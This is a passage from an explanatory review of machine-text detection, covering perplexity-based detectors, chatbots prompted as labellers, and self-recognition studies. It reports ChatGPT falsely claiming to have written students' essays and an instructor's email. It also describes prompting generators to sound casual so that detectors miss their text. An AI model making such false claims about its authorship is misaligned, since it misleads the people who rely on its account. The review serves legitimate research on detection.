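where μ is the log-probability one would expect if the model had picked every word itself, and σ is the standard deviation. In the four-word example, the expected log-probability is 0.44 × log 0.44 + 0.33 × log 0.33 + 0.15 × log 0.15 + 0.08 × log 0.08, or −1.21. The word "all" has a log-probability of −0.82, which is 0.39 above the expectation, and "that" is 1.31 below it. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole text and divides by σ. If an unusual subject makes every continuation uncertain, μ falls along with the text's own log-probability, so the subject largely cancels out.

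Fast-DetectGPT does all of this in a single pass through the text. It took about four minutes to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. Its average AUROC was 0.96 on text from ChatGPT and 0.91 on text from GPT-4, again without access to either model.

### Two models at once

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, show how a text's subject can make detection harder. They had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words are easy to predict given that request, but a detector has only the answer. Without the request, "capybara" and "astrophysics" appear together for no apparent reason, and the answer's perplexity is higher than that of typical human text.

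Binoculars, their detector, uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. Its score is

score = average surprise of the actual words / average surprise of the words Falcon-7B would predict,

with the instruction-trained model measuring the surprise in both cases. If p is Falcon-7B's probability for each possible word w and q is the other model's, the expected surprise at one position is −Σ p(w) log q(w). Hans and colleagues call its average over the text the cross-perplexity. The capybara text had an average surprise of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, so the expected surprise must have been about 3.0. Scores below 0.901 count as machine-written, and Binoculars labelled the text correctly. DetectGPT labelled it human.

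Fast-DetectGPT makes much the same correction by subtraction. But its score tends to grow with the length of the text, because the sum of the differences grows faster than σ, so it is hard to use one cut-off for short and long texts. Binoculars avoids this by averaging over the words. On news, stories and student essays, it detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000.

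### When the prompt is known

A labeller with access to the request could give it to the scoring model along with the text, and the capybara would no longer be improbable. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, tried this with news summaries by Meta's Llama 2. AUROC rose by at least 0.1 for all ten detectors. The table gives the results for the detectors described above.

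| Detector | Text alone | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| Average log-rank | 0.485 | 0.999 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

The results in the right-hand column are probably too good, because Taguchi and colleagues added the prompt only to the machine texts. The prompt included the article to be summarised, and many words of a summary also appear in the article, so a human summary would also have become more predictable if the scoring model had been given the article first. Some of the gain therefore comes from this difference in treatment.

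The researcher with 10,000 reviews has no prompts, so the left-hand column is closer to their situation. In that column, the simpler measures do no better than guessing, far below the 0.89 to 0.93 reported in *Detecting the Machine*. DetectGPT was at a particular disadvantage because Taguchi and colleagues gave it five altered copies of each text instead of 100.

### Should the scoring model be the generator?

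The Grover study suggests that the scoring model should be the one that wrote the text, since a generator's own probabilities best show which words its sampling leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues used three models to score each other's text and their own, and found that DetectGPT worked best when the scoring model had written the text. Averaged over all three generators, though, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scoring models than the larger GPT-J.

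Scoring text with the model that generated it helps less when the formula is better. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.989 when each of five generators scored its own text, and 0.968 when GPT-Neo scored the text from all five. GPT-Neo was one of the five, and without its text the averages are 0.987 and 0.960. DetectGPT's average over all five generators fell much more with the same switch, from 0.955 to 0.874.

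*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) used DetectGPT's method in a much larger comparison, with 23 scoring models and 15 generators. The best scoring model overall was one of the smallest, Meta's OPT with 125 million parameters. On text from ChatGPT, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the version of OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and 0.45 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

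Mireshghallah and colleagues propose that a model gives high probability to text from models of its own size or larger, but not to text from smaller ones. A large model also fits human writing closely, so it gives human text a high probability too, which narrows the gap between the scores of human and machine text. The gap is wider with a small model because it fits human writing less well. In line with this, they found that models stopped partway through training worked better for scoring than the finished versions.

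Small models detect machine-written text better than large ones when neither model generated it, but the small OPT still scored 0.07 lower on average than the generators did on their own text. Models from the generator's family also did slightly better than unrelated ones. On text from the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, that model itself scored 0.91, smaller OPT models scored 0.87 to 0.89, and a GPT-2 about the size of the smallest OPT scored 0.84.

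The preference for small models may also be specific to DetectGPT's method. When Baidya and colleagues used plain perplexity, moving from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.89 on ChatGPT's answers but raised it from 0.91 to 0.93 on Mistral's.

Work from 2026 supports both sides. *kNNProxy* describes a way to bring a scoring model's probabilities closer to the generator's without retraining the scoring model. The method improved Fast-DetectGPT, and Binoculars reached an average AUROC of 0.990 across a range of generators when one of its two models was adjusted this way. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* derives a score from a small Llama base model (one billion parameters) and its instruction-trained version. This method averaged 91.8% on a standard set of tests, more than Binoculars, but the study did not try larger models.

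On this evidence, the generator is usually the best scoring model if the researcher knows which model it is and can get its probabilities. Companies often reveal only some of these probabilities, but *Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to estimate the rest so that a closed model can be used for scoring. If the generator is unknown, no rule for choosing a substitute by size or family holds across methods, and Bao and colleagues say that the best substitute "remains unclear". Substitutes probably work because they share training text with the generator. Hans and colleagues suggest that Binoculars can detect text from unrelated generators because modern models have similar designs and learn from much the same web pages. The RoBERTa results on Grover's articles fit this explanation.

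### Why predictable human writing gets the wrong label

All these scores measure how likely a model would be to write the text, but people can write text that scores as likely too. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 famous texts, and it labeled three as machine-written. The US Constitution had the most machine-like score, 0.76. It appears so often in training data that models can predict it almost word for word.

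Text can be predictable without being famous, because some kinds of writing leave the writer little choice. *Assaying the Robustness of Zero-Shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared stories with computer code, where strict rules limit what can come next. Average log-probability separated human from machine stories with an AUROC of 0.965, but human from machine code with an AUROC of only 0.710. For human code and machine stories, the AUROC fell to 0.348, which means that the human code looked more machine-like than the machine story in about two pairs out of three.

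A review like "Great kettle, fast delivery, would buy again" is closer to code than to a story in this respect. Suppose the researcher uses a cut-off set on stories. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT could catch 87% of ChatGPT's stories while flagging 1% of human ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 reviews are machine-written, those rates would give 870 correct flags and 90 wrong ones. If stock phrases in the human reviews raise the false positive rate to 10%, there would be 900 wrong flags.

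People who write in a second language may be at particular risk, since they may rely more on common words and set phrases. Hans and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues (2023) in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of essays by non-native speakers from an English test. Binoculars correctly labelled 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, and the same share after someone had corrected the grammar. The bias therefore isn't inevitable, but the two studies used different essays, so they don't show how Binoculars would have done on the test essays.

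A larger sample of human writing would help set the cut-off, but human writing is hard to sample well. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) represented texts as points in space and found that human texts were further apart on average (0.47) than machine texts (0.30). They argue that a boundary drawn from a few kinds of human text will fail on others, and propose modelling only the machine text and labelling everything far from it as human. This should protect unusual writers more than predictable ones, whose texts may lie among the machine texts.

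No formula can fully separate texts that both a person and a machine might have written. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, report a limit that applies to every detector that judges from the text alone:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2.

Here V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of machine texts and human texts that fall in any one set. If the two kinds of text never overlap, V is 1 and a perfect AUROC is possible. If V is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. V rises with the amount of text from the same source, unless the human and machine distributions are identical, so a researcher can judge an account with 50 reviews more reliably than a single two-line review.

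## Asking a language model whether a text is machine-written

The scores described so far come from probabilities that most chatbot users never see. Anyone can instead paste a text into a chatbot and ask whether a machine wrote it.

### From a question to a label

The question, the text and any instructions together make up the prompt. For some of the models they tested, Baidya and colleagues used the question "Was this text generated by an AI language model?", followed by the text and a request to answer yes or no. A program then takes the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

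machine score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no)).

If "yes" has a raw score of 2 and "no" a raw score of 3, the machine score is about 0.27. With a cut-off of 0.5, the program labels the text "human".

Unlike perplexity, this score depends on what the model has learned about the difference between human and machine writing.

A researcher can also ask the model to write a numerical score. Baidya and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate seven features of each text from 0 to 10, such as formulaic phrases and personal voice, and to report the average multiplied by ten. In other tests, they had models write an analysis before giving a verdict. In their first attempt with Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, nearly nine in ten answers contained no usable verdict because a setting was wrong and a length limit cut the analysis short.

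### Why a model can't remember writing a text

A chatbot can't remember writing an essay in an earlier conversation the way a person might, because a model's parameters stay the same while it generates text. If someone pastes the essay into a new conversation and asks "Did you write this?", the model has the same information as it would for an essay by anyone else. A company may keep copies of old conversations, but the model can't use them unless the company supplies them.

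*AI Has an Eye for AI*, a June 2026 post by the blogger n8programs, explains that Google's Gemini can identify images made by Google's AI by using a watermark check. Its answers give the mistaken impression that the model recognised the images by eye.

In May 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, he gave a zero to the work that ChatGPT flagged and marked the whole class as incomplete. Reddit users then asked ChatGPT whether it had written the email he had sent to the class. TweakTown's *Professor fails his entire class after ChatGPT told him they all cheated* quotes ChatGPT's reply that it had written the email and that it wouldn't have a record of helping someone draft one.

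One student showed the instructor the timestamps that Google Docs had saved while she wrote her essays. Texas A&M University-Commerce later said that nobody had failed the class or lost the chance to graduate over the matter. Several students had cleared their names, one had admitted to using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The instructor eventually reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

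### Lopsided errors

Bhattacharjee and Liu tested this use of ChatGPT a few weeks later, on news articles written by people and by 19 text generators. They used GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and the more capable GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 tended to answer "human". It labelled only about 4% of the human articles as machine-written, but for most generators it caught fewer than half of the machine articles. It labelled two of about 2,000 articles written by ChatGPT as machine-written and more than half as human, and its answers on the rest were unclear.

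GPT-4 made the opposite error, labelling more than 95% of the human articles as machine-written. It also caught 97% to 100% of the articles from the 19 generators, so a test on machine-written articles alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

GPT-4's habit varied between sets of human-written texts. It correctly labelled almost all human-written articles from The New York Times and film reviews from the website IMDb. Bhattacharjee and Liu suspect that stray characters, left over from copying the first set of human articles off the web, caused its errors on that set. The wording of the prompt also affected the labels. When they gave GPT-3.5 a list of three permitted answers, it often gave an answer that was not on the list, and it mislabelled texts that it had labelled correctly when asked a simpler question.

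A model that favours one label may still give answers that help separate human from machine-written texts. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, gave GPT-4o solutions to programming exercises, some written by first-year engineering students and some by GPT-4o itself. They asked for a yes or no in one test and for the percentage likelihood of machine authorship in another. On one exercise, GPT-4o answered "yes" for 42% of the machine solutions and 3% of the students', which made most machine solutions false negatives. Its average likelihood estimates were 91% for the machine solutions and 73% for the students'. If a researcher treated anything above 50% as machine-written, the typical student solution would be a false positive. In both tests GPT-4o rated the machine solutions as more machine-like on average, so much of the error came from where the line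 between the two labels fell.

### Correcting a tendency to answer "no"

If a model is biased towards one answer regardless of the text, a program can measure the bias and remove it. Suppose a model is asked whether a machine wrote each of two reviews, and it gives these raw scores.

| Actual origin | Raw score for "yes" | Raw score for "no" | Machine score | Machine score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
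| machine | 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| human | 0 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Both machine scores are below 0.5, so the program labels both reviews "human". The average raw score is 0.5 for "yes" and 3.5 for "no". Subtracting these averages leaves 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no" on the machine review, and −0.5 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" on the human one, so both labels are now correct.

A researcher can also ask the opposite question, "Was this text written by a human?", so that "no" means "machine". If the model leans towards "no", this change alone would turn false negatives into false positives. But the researcher can cancel a lean that is equally strong in both questions by asking both and averaging the two machine scores before the last step, while they are still differences between raw scores.

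Baidya and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2-13B was strongly biased towards answering "no". To correct for this, they swapped the question and subtracted the model's average raw scores on 50 prompts like those in the test. Uncorrected AUROCs ranged from 0.363 to 0.705. The corrected version reached 0.81 on both ChatGPT's and Mistral-7B's answers to questions when Llama replied with a single word.

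They credit both corrections for the improvement, but subtracting the average can't have raised the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Subtraction moves every score in the same direction and leaves the order unchanged, as in the table, where the machine review scores higher both before and after. The gain must therefore have come from the new question or from some other change to the prompt, which also described the model as a linguistics researcher studying writing styles. Subtraction does affect the labels, because it determines which texts fall on each side of 0.5.

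Even after correction, Llama-2-13B made many mistakes. Among 200 texts from the ChatGPT set, it flagged 21 human texts as machine-written and missed 36 machine-written ones. In the Mistral set, it wrongly flagged 28 and missed 22.

Subtracting the average also assumes that roughly half the texts are machine-written. Baidya and colleagues took their 50 prompts from test sets that were half human and half machine, so the average fell between the two groups. If only 1,000 of the researcher's 10,000 reviews are machine-written, the average will be close to the value for a typical human review. Subtracting it would put the cut-off there, and the program might flag nearly half of the human reviews. The researcher would need either a balanced sample of known origin or a good estimate of the machine-written share, which is often what they are trying to find out.

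Changing the cut-off doesn't help when the model rates human text as more likely to be machine-written than machine text. Leinonen and Denny also tested one-sentence answers to a question about the readability of some code. GPT-4o labelled 67% of the students' answers as machine-written, but only 30% of its own. When they had told it to write like a student, with typos and informal language, it labelled only 0.4% of its own answers as machine-written. A typical online review is closer in length to these answers than to an essay.

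Simpler methods also matched or outperformed prompting in tests by Baidya and colleagues. Among the models they asked directly, GPT-4o-mini did best, with an AUROC of 0.85 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.91 on Mistral's. Plain perplexity from the smallest GPT-2 did better on the first set and equally well on the second, and a RoBERTa trained on labelled examples of the same kind exceeded 0.999 on both. Prompted models with fewer than two billion parameters performed close to chance. Asking for an analysis first raised Llama-2-13B to 0.88 and 0.90, though on only 30 texts from each set, and lowered GPT-4o-mini to 0.81 and 0.77, on 50 from each.

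### Three generations of labellers

The models in those tests are now old. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from three generations: two from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25, and eight from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 human texts from a public collection and a matching writing prompt for each, such as a request to explain the ideal gas law in 150 to 300 words. Each of the 15 models responded to every prompt, producing 15,000 machine texts. The models were told to write plain, continuous prose so that headings and bullet points wouldn't reveal which texts were machine-written. Each model then labelled every text as "human" or "machine" and explained its choice. After missing and garbled answers were dropped, 233,428 judgements remained.

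The table gives the average results for each generation of labellers, in per cent. The accuracy figures count human and machine texts equally, so guessing would give 50.

| Labellers | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate, 2023–24 text | False negative rate, 2024–25 text | False negative rate, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 52.0 | 13.0 | 84.1 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| 2024–25 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 48.1 |
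| 2026 | 93.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 13.4 |

The oldest models called most texts human, much as GPT-3.5 had in 2023. The 2026 models mislabelled far fewer texts, both human and machine-written, although they missed about twice as many texts from their own generation of models as from earlier ones. Accuracy depended much more on which model labelled a text than on which model wrote it, and models were not consistently better at labelling their own text.

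The averages hide large differences between models. In the middle generation, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and flagged many human texts as machine-written, while Qwen2.5-72B labelled almost everything "human" and was right 48% of the time. Among the 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 99.2% and GPT-5.5 98.8%, but three others scored only about 84% or 85%. A researcher therefore can't assume that every recent model is accurate enough.

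At the 2026 models' average rates on 2026 text, a model labelling the 10,000 reviews would catch 866 of the 1,000 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 324 of the 9,000 human-written ones. About 27% of the flagged reviews would be human-written. This is much better than the earlier detector with a 20% false positive rate, which flagged three human-written reviews for every machine-written one, but a flag is still a poor basis for accusing anyone.

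Real reviews could produce more errors than this. The human texts in the study had been public since 2024, so some of the newer models may have trained on them, which could make those texts easier to recognise as human. The generators were also not told to avoid detection. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) tested such instructions on GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using each model both to write explanations of computing topics and to detect machine-written ones. With ordinary prompts, each model identified at least 23 of the 25 texts by each generator as machine-written. When the generators were told to write more casually and avoid sounding like a machine, GPT-4 Turbo identified none of Gemini's 25 texts, Claude identified four, and Gemini itself identified one.

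All three models also did badly on human prose. Burger and colleagues tested them on 25 passages from textbooks, research papers and teaching materials written before 2020. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 22 of them as machine-written, Gemini eight and Claude seven. The sample is small and the results date from mid-2025, but they suggest that formal explanatory writing is especially prone to false positives. The human texts in the larger study covered a broader range of topics and styles.

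### Does training on machine text explain the improvement?

The 2026 models differ from their predecessors in many ways, and Yuan and colleagues did not try to separate these differences. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs argues that the main one is exposure to machine-written text. Early chatbots trained on text from before machine writing was common on the web, so they had little chance to learn what it looks like. Newer models have trained on plenty of it.

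Pangram, which sells a detector, supplied the credits that paid for the tests, and its chief executive suggested the idea. The texts came from a dataset Pangram had published. The post discloses all this. It ends by advising against using general-purpose models as detectors and recommending Pangram's product instead, so that advice warrants some caution. The main trend is easier to trust because Yuan and colleagues also found it in different texts.

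The first test had 50 human passages and 50 machine versions of them. The models had to answer in one word. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, GPT-4.1 71% and Claude Opus 4 69%, and by early 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were above 90%. With only 100 passages, luck can shift a score by several points, so the gap between GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 doesn't show which is better, but the overall rise is far too large for chance. The rise also can't be due to the newer models' ability to reason at length, because the models had to answer without reasoning first.

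To separate exposure from general ability, n8programs added eight labelled examples to the prompt, four human and four machine. Such examples affect the model's next answer without changing its parameters. GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 85%. A few examples shouldn't have helped so much if GPT-4 had been too weak for the task. The later GPT models gained less from examples, as one would expect if they had already learned the difference between human and machine text in training.

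A second test used 1,526 passages, half of them written by humans, that Qwen 3.7 Plus had mislabelled twice. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 labelled 86.8% of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 72.9%. With eight examples of each kind, the figures rose to 96.2% and 93.8%, which closed most of the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5 with reasoning had a false positive rate of 4.59%, the lowest in this test and close to the 5.6% average that the post cites for five expert human readers. Because n8programs chose difficult passages, the rate on ordinary text is probably lower.

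Baidya and colleagues found the opposite effect. When they added labelled examples to the prompt, AUROC fell for all five of their larger models on both sets of answers.

| Model | ChatGPT's answers, no examples | ChatGPT's answers, with examples | Mistral's answers, no examples | Mistral's answers, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.458 | 0.664 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.503 | 0.751 | 0.596 |
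| Llama-2-13B | 0.812 | 0.668 | 0.810 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.669 | 0.315 | 0.729 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.909 | 0.782 |

One likely reason for the conflict is the difference between the models. GPT-4 is much larger than the four open models in the table, and smaller models may be worse at working out what a set of examples has in common. But this explanation is only a guess for GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI has not published its size.

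The two studies also chose their examples differently. For each text, n8programs drew examples at random, with equal numbers of each label. Baidya and colleagues used three or five examples, so the labels couldn't be evenly split. From a pool of 30, they picked the examples that shared the most vocabulary with the text. If the text answered a question about tax, for example, the model might see a human answer about tax and copy its label. Qwen2.5-14B's AUROC of 0.315 is well below chance, so something about the examples was pushing its answers the wrong way.

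The measures also differ: the post reports accuracy, and the table reports AUROC. A model that gives nearly every text the same label has an accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test, even if its underlying scores rank the texts well. In 2023, GPT-4 gave nearly every news article the same label. Eight examples, half with each label, show the model what machine writing looks like, but they also show that both labels are common. Some of GPT-4's rise from 52% to 85% may therefore have come from correcting a bias toward one label. AUROC is unaffected by a bias that is the same for every text, so correcting one could not have raised the scores of the models in the table.

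Computing GPT-4's AUROC with and without examples would settle this. If the AUROC is already high without examples, GPT-4 could tell the texts apart and mainly needed a better cut-off. If it rises sharply with examples, they taught the model something about machine writing, as n8programs believes.

Exposure to machine text can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 came out in 2026 and presumably trained on plenty of it, yet they were right only about 84% of the time in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, compared with 99% for GPT-5.5. Exposure probably did help, though. Qwen's Plus series went from 55% to 83% between two releases two months apart, which looks more like a change in training than a gradual gain in general ability.

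### What the written reasons are worth

A teacher or editor may find a model's explanation more convincing than a score alone. Yuan and colleagues asked for the label before the explanation. Because a model generates text in order, the explanation could not have affected the label, although models that reason before answering may have already considered some of the same points.

The researchers closely examined 140 of the texts, each with labels and explanations from six models. The models often pointed to the same feature and drew opposite conclusions. In a passage about medical malpractice written by GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 took the specific examples and coherence as signs of a human author, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the predictable transitions and even tone as signs of a machine. Mixtral, a model from Mistral AI, treated the sensory details and personal memories in a travel piece it had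 written as lived experience. GPT-5.5 called the anecdote decorative and the phrases familiar, and correctly labeled the piece machine-written.

Yuan and colleagues also counted how often certain words appeared in the explanations. Mixtral mentioned coherence or transitions in 83% of the explanations for machine texts it caught and 86% of those for machine texts it missed, so a mention of coherence is almost no help in judging whether its label is right. Mentions of structure were more informative for GPT-4o, which made them in 91% of the explanations for machine texts it caught and 33% of those for machine texts it missed. But the count only records whether a word appears, so "specific examples" and "a lack of specific examples" both count as mentions of specificity.

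A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Burger and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence. GPT-4 Turbo's averaged 89.9% when it was right and 89.1% when it was wrong, and Gemini's two averages were just as close. Claude's were slightly further apart, at 87.5% and 83.5%. The researchers also dismiss the reasons the models gave as rationalisations after the fact, though they didn't analyse those reasons systematically.

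An explanation can still be useful if it points to something a reader can check. One human-written text in the closer analysis had parts missing. One model cited the gaps as a sign of machine writing, while GPT-5.5 attributed them to faulty copying and answered "human". GPT-5.5 was right, but the gaps came from how someone collected the text rather than from its author. If clues like this account for some of the newer models' accuracy, those models will be less accurate on cleanly copied human reviews.

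## Whether models recognise their own writing

A chatbot can correctly label its own text "machine", which is self-detection, or correctly answer that it wrote the text, which is self-recognition. Suppose someone pastes three kettle reviews into a new conversation with GPT-5.5, asks two questions about each and gets these answers.

| Author of the review | "Human or machine?" | "Did you write this?" |
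|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | machine | no |
| Claude | machine | no |
| a customer | human | no |

GPT-5.5 labelled all three reviews correctly, including its own. But when asked "Did you write this?" about each one, it answered no every time, so it was right about the other two reviews but failed to recognise its own.

Some tests can't separate a model's ability to recognise its own writing from its ability to tell machine writing from human writing. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model a human text and the model's own continuation of it, and ask which one it is more likely to have written. They call this recognising its own traces without memory of the context. A model that can tell human writing from machine writing will pass even if it can't tell its own writing from another model's, so a test of self-recognition also needs text from other models.

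A test of self-detection also needs to measure how well the model detects other models' texts. If it detects 90% of its own texts and 90% of theirs, having written the text gave it no advantage.

### Three chatbots in 2023

Caiado and Hahsler (2023), in *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot might detect its own text because it can check whether the words fit the patterns it uses to generate text. They had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each write essays on 50 topics, and collected 50 human passages from the BBC's website. They then asked each chatbot whether a text matched its own writing pattern and choice of words. Each chatbot was scored on its own essays and the human passages. Bard was right 94% of the time, ChatGPT 83% and Claude 45%, compared with 50% for guessing.

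They also gave each chatbot the other two chatbots' essays. The rates they report imply the following numbers of flagged texts, out of 50 from each source.

| Labeller | ChatGPT's essays | Bard's essays | Claude's essays | Human passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45 | 25 | 30 | 12 |
| Bard | 2 | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude | 5 | 20 | 2 | 7 |

How to interpret Bard's row depends on what Bard was asked. Caiado and Hahsler describe the task for other chatbots' essays as telling human from machine text, and if that was the question, Bard did very badly. But if they asked Bard whether those essays matched its own writing pattern, "no" was the right answer, and Bard recognised its own writing almost perfectly.

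Some of the differences also come from the essays themselves. ZeroGPT, a separate detector, was right 78% of the time when the machine essays were Bard's, 66% when they were ChatGPT's and 40% when they were Claude's, so Bard's were probably the easiest to detect. The results changed a lot when each chatbot rewrote its own essays. Claude's accuracy rose from 45% on its original essays to 83% on the rewritten ones, while ChatGPT's fell from 83% to 58%.

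### Six models, then fifteen

*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reported a more general advantage. Six models each wrote 1,000 texts, and each then labelled the texts from all six along with 1,000 human ones. The table gives each model's F1 score, in per cent, on its own texts and its average score on the other five models' texts.

| Labeller | Own text | Other models' text |
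|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2-72B | 68.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.4 | 56.5 |

All six models scored higher on their own text than they did on average on the other models' text, and all except GPT-4o mini scored highest on their own. Both Llama models and the smaller Qwen scored second highest on text from the other model in their family, so part of the advantage may come from writing patterns shared within a family.

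Yuan and colleagues, who include five of the same researchers, compared 15 models using the same human texts and writing prompts. No model was most accurate on its own text. They compared each model's accuracy on its own text with its average accuracy on text by other models of the same generation. They randomly resampled the 1,000 prompts 10,000 times to estimate how much each difference could vary by chance. They also used a stricter significance threshold than usual, because 15 tests would otherwise be likely to produce a false positive.

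Four models were significantly better on their own text: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.7, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Three were significantly worse: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. The other eight showed no clear difference.

Each model labelled the same human texts in every comparison, so any gap in accuracy comes from the machine texts. These make up half the test, so a gap of one point means the model caught about two more of every 100 machine texts. MiMo, whose gap was 5.9 points, caught about 12 more of every 100 of its own texts than of its contemporaries'. Claude's gap was 0.86 points, or fewer than two texts in 100.

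### Why the comparison texts have to match

Newer models' texts are harder to detect, so a 2026 model will seem worse at detecting its own text if that text is compared with text from 2023. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was right 79.1% of the time on its own text, 79.1% on average for the other 2026 models and 89.5% for the older ones. The age of the texts explains the whole five-point gap between its accuracy on its own text and its average for all 14 other models.

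The table shows how the choice of comparison changes the result for nine of the models. Each figure is the model's accuracy on its own text minus its average accuracy on the other texts, in percentage points.

| Labeller | Compared with its own generation | Compared with all 14 other models |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | +5.90 | +0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.96 | +7.12 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | +1.86 | +0.89 |
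| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.86 | +0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.05 | −5.16 |
| GPT-4o | −0.99 | +1.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.06 | −5.34 |
| GLM-5.1 | −5.76 | −7.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −8.15 | −3.55 |

Including the 2026 models even changes the sign of GPT-4o's result. Their text is harder to label than GPT-4o's, which makes GPT-4o look good at detecting its own text.

Matching models by generation doesn't make their texts equally detectable. Llama's text was the easiest of all 15 to detect. Llama, GPT-4o and GLM-4 each did about three points better on it than on text from Llama's contemporaries, and DeepSeek-V3 did ten points better. Llama's significant advantage on its own text therefore doesn't come from having written it. Similarly, some of Gemini's apparent weakness on its own text comes from how it writes, since three other 2026 models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo and Qwen3.6, also had their lowest accuracy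 on Gemini's text.

The age of the texts can't explain why Ji and colleagues got such different results, since their six models were all of a similar age. Both studies tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's F1 advantage on its own text was 7.6 points in the earlier study and −1.0 in the later one, and Llama's was 10.0 and 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier results are "likely accidental or contain errors". Chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap with 1,000 texts from each model. A difference in method is more plausible, because the later study banned headings and lists, which would remove any formatting habits that helped a model detect its own text.

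The researcher with 10,000 reviews has no good reason to prefer or avoid the suspected generator as a labeller. The differences in overall accuracy between models are much larger than any effect of a model labelling its own writing.

### The claim that a model can't detect its own text

Baidya and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a model "cannot reliably detect its own outputs". They base this on Mistral-7B's AUROC of between 0.363 and 0.540 when labelling the machine answers it had written for one of their two test sets.

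Mistral is only one model, and it may have been a poor labeller overall. To find out, the researchers would need to compare its results on its own answers with its results on ChatGPT's. They report no such comparison, and their tables of results and settings for prompted models omit it.

The prompt may also explain Mistral's low scores. Llama-2-13B scored as low as 0.363 in the same study before Baidya and colleagues corrected its prompt, which they blamed for the result. A score of 0.363 means that the model tended to rate human text as more machine-like, so reversing its answers would have given 0.637. If Mistral's prompt had the same fault, its scores are not evidence about whether it can recognise its own writing.

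Later results contradict the general claim. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the 2026 models were right 91.3% of the time on average when the machine texts were their own, and GPT-5.5 was right 98.8% of the time. Baidya and colleagues also extend their warning to detectors trained from the same model family as the generator, but Grover, fine-tuned on labelled examples, detected its own articles with 92% accuracy.

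### Asking ten models who wrote a text

Self-recognition is harder to find. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every text was machine-written, so telling machine text from human text did not help.

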